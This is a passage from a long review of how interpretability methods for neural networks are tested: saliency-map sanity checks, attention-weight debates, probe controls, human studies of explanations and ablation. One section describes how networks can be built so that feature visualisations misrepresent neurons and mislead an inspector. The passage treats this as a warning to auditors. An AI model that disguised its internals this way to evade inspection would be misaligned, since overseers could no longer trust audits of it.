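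Particle physicists could estimate how often a photograph like a "golden event" would turn up by chance. But in 2020 nobody had measured how often a composed image shows dog fur for a neuron that has no special connection with dogs, so a picture full of dogs was poor evidence for a dog detector. Dog fur could well be common in such images, because more than a hundred of the thousand categories in the version of ImageNet that researchers used for training are dog breeds.

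A single example is even weaker evidence of how common something is, or of why it happens. The 2020 claim that networks pack unrelated features together to save space relied largely on the circuit involving the car and the dogs. Cammarata writes that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that to his knowledge no one has published a second one with the right shape. The same limit applies to the corrections. If 4e:55 responds to V shapes, that neuron has a simpler explanation than people thought, but other puzzling neurons may not. The evidence for Cammarata's general claim therefore has to come from the retrained models and the audits of many neurons.

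## Control experiments on saliency maps, attention weights and probes

A control experiment applies a method to a case where it should find nothing and checks whether it finds something anyway. Counting how often dog fur appears in images composed for unrelated neurons would be one example. In 2018 and 2019, researchers published influential controls for three other methods of interpreting a network. Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most affected the output. Attention weights are numbers that some language models assign to the words of a text, and many authors had treated them as a record of which words mattered. The third method is to train a probe on the network's activations. The controls exposed weaknesses in all three methods, and critics then found weaknesses in several of the controls.

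### What a saliency map measures

Suppose a network gives a photograph x the score S for the class "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency map assigns to each pixel xᵢ the value

|∂S/∂xᵢ|

This is the size of the derivative, or gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. A computer calculates the values for all pixels at once by working backwards from the score through the layers.

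On a clean plus sign, the plus-sign network's map gives the centre pixel a value of 2, because that pixel feeds both V and H. The other four pixels of the plus get 1 and the corners get 0. On an empty grid the whole map is 0, because a tiny change to any pixel leaves the output at 0, even though lighting the right five pixels would change the answer. A gradient map therefore describes the network's sensitivity near one input, not everything the answer depends on.

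Gradient maps of real photographs look like speckled noise, so researchers invented variants that give cleaner pictures. By 2018 there were many, and people often chose between them by eye.

### Maps of a scrambled network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should look very different once that learning is gone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed maps for an image classifier called Inception v3, then replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and computed the maps again. They repeated this down the network, block by block, until they had randomised all 17 blocks and nothing the network had learned was left. They also randomised individual layers separately.

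In their other test, Adebayo and his colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothes and handwritten digits after shuffling the labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new pictures. The researchers compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. They argued that a map of a CT scan could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses if it stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

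| Method | How it makes the map | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the score for each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's own value | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a blank image to the photograph, times the difference between the two | Mixed |
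| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Failed |

Guided backpropagation outlined the junco in a photograph just as clearly for a network with entirely random weights as for the trained one. When a network was trained on images of digits with shuffled labels, the method's maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

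The results were mixed because gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply gradients by the image's pixel values. A photograph multiplied by random noise still looks like the photograph, and a black background stays black whatever the gradient is, so the bird remained visible in these maps. But the signs of the values, which separate pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it, became random almost as soon as the top layers did. A rank correlation that took account of sign fell to about zero, even though viewers could easily miss the difference.

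The researchers also ran an edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network. Its output looked strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation. Someone who already knows where the bird is sees its outline and concludes that the network relied on the bird. Adebayo and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the danger that Galison compared to Narcissus at the spring.

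### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had worked out the reason a few months earlier in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a randomly weighted convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to every patch of an image.

A two-pixel patch shows why guided backpropagation redraws the input image. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the network has many copies of each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter is active when its product with the patch is positive, so only copies of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active. Each copy has a random weight into the output, as often negative as positive. The true gradient is the sum of the active filters multiplied by these weights, and the positive and negative terms largely cancel, leaving noise. Guided backpropagation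 discards the negative weights, which leaves a sum of roughly equal numbers of (1, 1) and (1, −1). This sum points in the direction (1, 0), the same as the patch. The same happens for every patch, so the method reproduces the whole image, and nothing in the calculation depends on what the network has learned.

Nie and his co-authors proved that this holds for random networks with enough filters, on the order of a thousand for filters of the usual small size. The proof does not directly apply to trained weights, so they also ran experiments. They gave a trained classifier a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the class "tabby" and for other randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed greatly between classes, while the guided backpropagation maps were nearly the same.

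Their analysis also covers the tracing procedure that Zeiler and Fergus used in 2013. In networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, this procedure also partly recovers the input. Some of the detail in those early pictures therefore probably came from the photographs rather than the neurons. Zeiler and Fergus also used a sliding grey square as a check, and that method does not have this problem.

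### Objections to the randomisation tests

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images. If a photograph has one prominent object, a good map will outline it, and so will a map that merely finds edges. They made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and neither method's maps for a random network resembled its maps for a trained one. This version of the test gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

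The two sets of results are compatible. Guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network relies on when a researcher has designed the images to test this. On ordinary photographs, which are mostly what people debugging classifiers have, it can still fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

Alexander Binder and colleagues raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Parts of those layers with large activations tend to contribute strongly to the output whatever random weights lie above them, so even a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also pointed out that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the original. The test can justify rejecting a method, but it is a poor way to rank the methods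 that remain.

Adebayo's group had offered the tests as sanity checks, not as a verdict on existing methods, but later users have sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the check to a new image classifier, HiT, and finds that its maps change greatly under random weights. The paper treats this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees, although random noise would have scored the same.

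### Removing the marked pixels

A more direct way to test whether a saliency map marks the right pixels is to remove them. Sara Hooker and colleagues did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), using a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every image by the importance the map assigned them, blanked out a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. If the missing pixels carried useful information, accuracy should fall. Retraining was necessary because the original network had never seen images with blanked-out pixels and might have failed on them for that reason alone. It also took a lot of computation, since they trained five networks for every method and every share of pixels.

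In a first test on artificial data, where the informative inputs were known, the procedure worked as intended. On real images, many popular methods did no better than removing pixels at random.

Because ROAR retrains the network, the new network may learn to use pixels that the old one ignored. The test therefore measures which pixels are informative about the label more than which ones the original network used. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data, so the processing could not have added information about either. The scores often improved anyway, because ROAR favours blurry maps. A higher ranking is therefore not enough to show that a map contains more information about the network.

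Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved more general limits in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They considered methods that divide the credit for an output among the inputs, so that the shares add up to the difference between the output and some reference value. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which is popular in industry. They showed that, for a rich enough class of models, including neural networks, the same shares of credit are compatible with completely different behaviour near the input.

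An example with a single input x shows how this can happen. With a reference point of 0, integrated gradients always gives f(x) − f(0). The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so at x = 1 the method gives both an attribution of 1. But f is rising there, with a slope of 1, and g is falling, with a slope of −2. If the output were a credit score, an applicant at x = 1 who wanted to improve it would need to raise x under f and lower it under g, and could not work out which to do from the attribution alone.

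The theorem shows that attributions can mislead for some models, but not that they do so for typical trained networks. It also does not cover the plain gradient, whose values need not sum to any particular total and which would answer the applicant's question correctly. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, concludes that general-purpose attributions can be unreliable, while methods designed for a specific question can do much better. Oh adds that scientists can still use an imperfect explanation to suggest a hypothesis, provided they then test that hypothesis against the world.

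### The dispute over attention weights

In the 2010s, language researchers had a readout that seemed to need no extra method. Many of their models contained an attention mechanism. Such a model turns each word into a list of numbers h, computes a weight α for each word, and bases its answer on the weighted average

α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. Researchers often shaded the heavily weighted words in a text and presented the shading, at least implicitly, as the explanation for the model's answer.

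Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the answers of models that classified film reviews, news stories and hospital records, among other texts. Most were LSTMs that read a text word by word in both directions before an attention mechanism took a weighted average of the results. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the answer.

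"Attention is not Explanation" (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was about 0.1. Gradients and deletion results usually agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

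Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found quite different weights, which emphasized words such as "was", that left the prediction essentially unchanged. For many texts, a computer search could find weights almost as different from the originals as possible while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because the prediction depends on a few specific words.

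An LSTM carries information along the sentence, so the list of numbers at "was" also reflects "waste" and every other word. If the list at every position would lead to the same answer on its own, any set of attention weights gives that answer. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and their suspicion was supported when the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

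Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the substitute attention weights. A trained part of the model computes the real weights, but Jain and Wallace had bypassed it and chosen new weights for each text separately. An average film review has 179 words, so a search can adjust 179 weights to keep one output number fixed, and it would be surprising if it failed.

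Wiegreffe and Pinter tested how much the models needed attention. When they forced all the weights to be equal, performance on two sets of news texts hardly changed. On one, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, went from 0.964 to 0.960. Scrambling the weights is bound to do little harm on such a task, so they dropped both sets from the argument, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained the same model from eight different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. For patients without diabetes the weights already varied a lot, which made the alternative weights found by search less impressive.

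Wiegreffe and Pinter's fairest test of Jain and Wallace's idea was to train a second model to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, using one set of parameters for all texts. They succeeded, though the weights differed less from the original's than those found separately for each text. For film reviews, the second model matched the original's accuracy while its weights differed by a little over half the maximum possible amount.

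Finally, they gave attention weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation, to test whether the weights helped it. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original LSTM, but only 0.700 with weights from a rival model. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task. On the anaemia records, however, the rival's weights worked just as well.

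The two papers' results are less opposed than their titles suggest. Both pairs of researchers found that different weights can accompany the same predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter write that this should concern anyone who wants a single faithful account of the model's reasoning. They defend a weaker use, in which attention offers a plausible explanation but not necessarily the only one. Shaded text can hint at which words were useful, but it isn't evidence that the model would have answered differently without them. Deleting the words and running the model again tests that directly.

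Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova went further in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), arguing that researchers who want to measure how much each word contributed should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose, instead of attention. This advice is sound only for saliency methods that have themselves done well in control experiments. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues take up a broader complaint from Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, that attention heat maps help researchers form intuitions but often come without any claim that an experiment could refute. Jain and Wallace had to supply such a claim before they could test it.

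### Random labels for probes

A probe can be accurate because the activations represent the property, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task from almost anything. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to estimate the second effect. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word, using representations from ELMo, a language model that gives each word a list of numbers reflecting its context.

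For the control task they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. "The" might become a plural noun and "run" an adjective in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is no help with these tags. A probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

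They compared a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, with a small neural network. The linear probe gave 97.2% of words the correct part of speech, and the neural network 97.3%. With random tags, the linear probe got 71.2% right and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. Because the neural network can memorise arbitrary tags so well, it might have learned the real ones in much the same way, so its 0.1-point advantage is weak evidence about ELMo.

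Reducing the neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the most common way of regularizing probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

The control also changed a conclusion about ELMo. Earlier researchers had found that parts of speech were easier to read from its first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher in the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the raw words, so the probe may have scored well there by learning each word's usual tag.

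The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason for caution. Its probe, which prompts a language model, got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its result on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that only the probe can learn random tags. But the tags depend on which word is present, and the activations contain that information, so a representation that makes words easy to recognise lowers selectivity even if the probe is simple.

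Random labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes outperformed this control, so position alone cannot explain their results. The average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

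Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. The network may not use that information, just as the plus-sign network does not use its corner pixel. For some purposes it is enough to know that the information is present, and simple probes later became strong baselines for more elaborate methods.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In a standard analysis, the signal in parts of its brain appeared to track the photographs. Such an analysis tests thousands of small regions separately, and if each test has a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests will produce about ten. The researchers had left out the usual correction for the number of tests, as many neuroscientists then did, and their study became part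 of a wider re-examination of the field's statistics.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues apply the lesson to neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). They use "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The junco outlined for a random network is one example, and other researchers have reported similar results for sparse autoencoders.

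Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases. Others remain, because a probe on a random network can do far better than guessing. Méloux and his colleagues therefore compare the trained network with many random copies of the same design and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none matches, 20 random networks are enough to bring p below the customary threshold of 0.05.

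Méloux and his colleagues compared BERT, a well-known language model from 2018, with 100 copies that had random weights. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that "waste" goes with bad reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random copies. The comparison isolates what training added. The researchers caution that this does not show the other layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

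A third experiment revisited a claim by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that language models represent where places are in the world. In the small model Pythia-160M, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the numbers the model assigns to words before its layers process them. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was clearly larger than chance. The results still support the claim, but the layers contribute much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

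Méloux and his colleagues call this test a low bar. Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, but not what the difference was. They want researchers to name the rival explanations they mean to exclude and to build a control for each, such as a partly trained network, a network with one block randomised, or shuffled labels. They also ask for a statement of uncertainty. These requests stem from the problem of identification. If several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, a more precise measurement will not distinguish between them, and Méloux and his colleagues think a researcher should then report them all.

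Méloux and his colleagues argue that interpretability needs a general statistical programme, not just a separate technical repair for each failure. They point out that many of the repairs so far, including limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. The history of saliency maps and probes supports this point. It also shows that a control needs as much scrutiny as the method it tests, since random weights, retraining and random labels all turned out to have weaknesses. Méloux and his colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation, where a random network can't replace human readers.

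## Experiments on whether explanations help human readers

To find out whether an explanation helps readers, researchers have to test it on people. They can measure whether people feel that they understand a model, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they do a job better, such as catching a faulty model before a hospital uses it. These outcomes need separate measurements, because a person can feel sure of an explanation and still predict badly or miss the fault.

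### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

At the first level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, experts use the explanations in their real work. For example, doctors might use them to diagnose patients while a researcher counts the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help with the same task. Such experiments give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

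Human-grounded evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, instead of testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this method most appropriate once human experiments had validated the proxy.

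Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures little more than how they feel about them. Forward simulation measures whether people can correctly predict the model's output. Only application-grounded tests measure whether people do a job better. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks preserve what matters in the real ones.

### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

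Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied forward simulation to neurons inside a network. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that produced very low activation. They then asked which of two new photographs activated the neuron strongly. The reference images were either generated with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or taken from ImageNet. The researchers included the ImageNet photographs as a simple baseline that the generated images ought to beat.

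In the first experiment, ten people answered 82% of the questions correctly with composed images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap is larger than it looks, because guessing inflates both scores. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

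On that simple assumption, participants knew the answer 64% of the time with composed images and 84% of the time with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. The gap in correct answers was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were correct 72% of the time with composed images and 91% with photographs.

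People who knew about image networks did no better than people who did not. Neurons selected for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than randomly selected ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a modest effect of expertise or neuron selection.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the composed images were, and their average rating was neutral. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right answer. In this case, people predicted better than their sense of understanding suggested.

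One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test questions also used photographs. The researchers replied that explanations are meant to show how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but the test cannot measure the main benefit that Olah and his co-authors claimed for synthetic images, which is that they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what usually appears alongside it. Someone who sees nine photographs of baseballs and concludes that a neuron detects baseballs will correctly choose a tenth, even if the neuron responds only to the stitching.

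### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the experiment to nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. If superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, the larger networks should have been easier to interpret.

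The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people online and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons. About 76,000 of the responses passed their checks for attention and reliability. With photographs as references, people answered roughly 80% of the questions correctly for every network. The differences between networks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. People also did better with photographs than with composed images on every network tested with both.

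For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder by replacing the two most extreme photographs in ImageNet with ones near the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to 50% with composed ones. Neurons that were easy to predict with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy to predict with the less extreme ones.

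The drop may have occurred because people misunderstood what the neuron responds to, or because the neuron may respond to different things at different strengths. The researchers argued against the second explanation because activations tailed off smoothly and did not form separate clusters. But in the same InceptionV1, the weak activations of curve detectors had more varied causes than the strong ones, so a smooth distribution does not rule out that explanation. Either way, someone who has studied a neuron's top nine photographs knows much less about its ordinary behaviour than an 80% score suggests.

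Cammarata later claimed that a modern design made nearly all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such benefit from the modern designs they tested, but they did not test his retrained network. Asking people to predict the activations of that network's neurons, including moderate activations, would test whether the neurons are easy to understand or only easy to name.

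### Pictures that misrepresent a neuron

People who predict well from pictures need the pictures to reflect what the neuron does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which they do not. In one example they took a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that tells photographs from composed images. E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for anything that arises while a computer is composing an image. With a very large constant k, the circuit works like this:

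- B = max(0, D − kE)
- C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
- A = B + C

For a photograph, the large constant forces B to 0, and A equals F. While a computer is composing an image, C is 0 and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but an image composed to activate it shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit, and in one version made the composed images show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally made a mistake.

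Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. Composed images usually activate a neuron far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added neurons that activate only at that higher level. This made the pictures for all 512 neurons in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle do the same to hide something from an inspector, and the researchers advise against relying on such pictures to audit somebody else's model.

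They also tested an ordinary InceptionV1, since few networks contain a deliberate trick. For each output class, they composed an image and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Composed images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, photographs of cats caused activations about as similar to those from photographs of pizza as to those from a composed image of a cat.

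Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a generated picture of a cat does not need natural fur or lighting. A difference in the middle layers is more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. But the test used only output neurons, whose correct labels are known, so it does not show that the pictures of curve detectors were wrong. Evidence from photographs, drawings and weights also supported those pictures.

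Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs with the highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee useful predictions about other inputs, unless one already knows a great deal about the function. Take two possible neurons with one input x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x⁹ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁹

Both f and g increase throughout, from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so pictures of their extremes would be identical. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.002 and g is about 0.998, so any single guess for both is wrong by almost half the range for at least one of them.

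The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but composed images may still succeed in typical cases. Participants in the earlier experiments did use them to predict extreme activations, though their near-chance results on less extreme photographs fit the warning. Geirhos and his colleagues recommend using composed images to suggest ideas rather than confirm them, and combining them with other evidence.

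### Data scientists who trusted their tools

None of these experiments asked people to do a realistic job. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. One was the Python package for SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input and so can be drawn as a set of graphs. Both tools explained models that predicted income from US census data. Neither model was a neural network, but the tools charted which inputs mattered, as explanations of neural networks often do.

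The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For one, they replaced the real age of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38, which produced a sudden spike in predicted income at that age. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about it. Just one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

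Some participants used the charts to explain the problem away. One did not know why age 38 should raise income but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". Another concluded "All's good!" after a separate statistical test of the ages agreed with SHAP, although the test used the same corrupted data as SHAP.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real explanations. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect on them. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about equally ready for use. Across the survey, only 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low, and 14.2% were neutral.

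People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately and found them less tiring than people who used SHAP. Explanations often failed to reveal errors, and people trusted them anyway. But the study had no group without a tool, so it does not show that people would have found more errors without explanations.

### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Julius Adebayo, who had led the randomisation tests of saliency maps, included such a group in a later experiment. He and his colleagues studied networks that wrongly rely on a spurious cue, which predicts the right label in the training data but has no real connection with it. For instance, a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the hand may learn that one hospital's tag usually appears on images of younger children.

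Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some networks that relied on a planted cue and others that did not. They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

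Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has named in advance. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The median recommendations were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
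|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning, which is fair if the aim is to get people to reject a faulty model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV did raise some doubt about the faulty model among unwarned participants, lowering its rating from 4 to 3 while the sound model stayed at 4. With influence functions, the rating was 3 in every case, which suggests that participants were cautious in general and could not tell the models apart.

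The researchers' measurements that did not involve human participants help explain the weak result. A saliency map can mark a hospital tag only on an image that has one, so someone who does not suspect the tag may never look at an image that would reveal the problem. The maps also often marked the tag when the network did not rely on it. None of the maps reliably showed that a network relied on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

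*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes that some explanations may help detect unknown cues, and it offers a score for comparing types of explanation. But even if explanations of sound and faulty models differ measurably, a person who sees only one model's explanations may not notice anything wrong.

### Do brain images persuade?

Several of Kaur's participants said that the charts had made them trust the tool. Psychologists have tested whether brain images have a similar effect. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students short invented articles with faulty arguments. One claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning more highly when the article included a brain image than when it had a bar graph or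 no picture, although the image added no information.

A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with equally colourful maps of brain activity that were harder to recognise as a brain. The difference was small and passed the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, and those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion.

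Many authors cited these findings as proof that brain images mislead people. Michael, Newman and colleagues tried to build on them but had trouble reproducing the effect, as they reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They repeated the third experiment, which had given the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original ones, they estimated that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

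Adding neuroscience wording persuaded readers more than adding brain images did. Deena Weisberg and colleagues had earlier added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations were bad and merely restated the finding, as *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes. Michael and colleagues repeated that study five times and estimated that the extra wording made bad explanations more satisfying by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. The BBC article already contained neuroscience, so a picture may have added little. Cayce Hook, who studied the question with Martha Farah, told Lisa Munoz of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that any special persuasive power was "not necessarily a property of brain images themselves". These results give interpretability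 researchers a reason to be as wary of technical wording as of attractive pictures, although none of the participants was judging a neural network.

The one known exception is the fifth experiment in Schweitzer, Baker and Risko's *Fooled By the Brain* (2013), which found an effect of brain images when people could compare them directly with other ways of showing the data. The other four experiments found no effect. Asking people to choose the better of two explanations sets up the same kind of comparison, so an attractive picture may influence them most there. Asking them to predict what the model will do is safer, because the researcher can check their predictions.

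## Interventions on a network's internal parts

Someone who can predict which photographs activate a neuron may still not know whether the network needs that neuron. The plus-sign network, for example, does not need C. From about 2018, more researchers tested what the parts of a network do by changing them. They could run a network twice on the same input and change a single internal number the second time. Scientists who experiment on people lack this advantage, because a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time.

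### Removing the selective neurons

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part to see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether the neurons with the clearest preferences are also the most important. For each neuron in an image classifier they calculated

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

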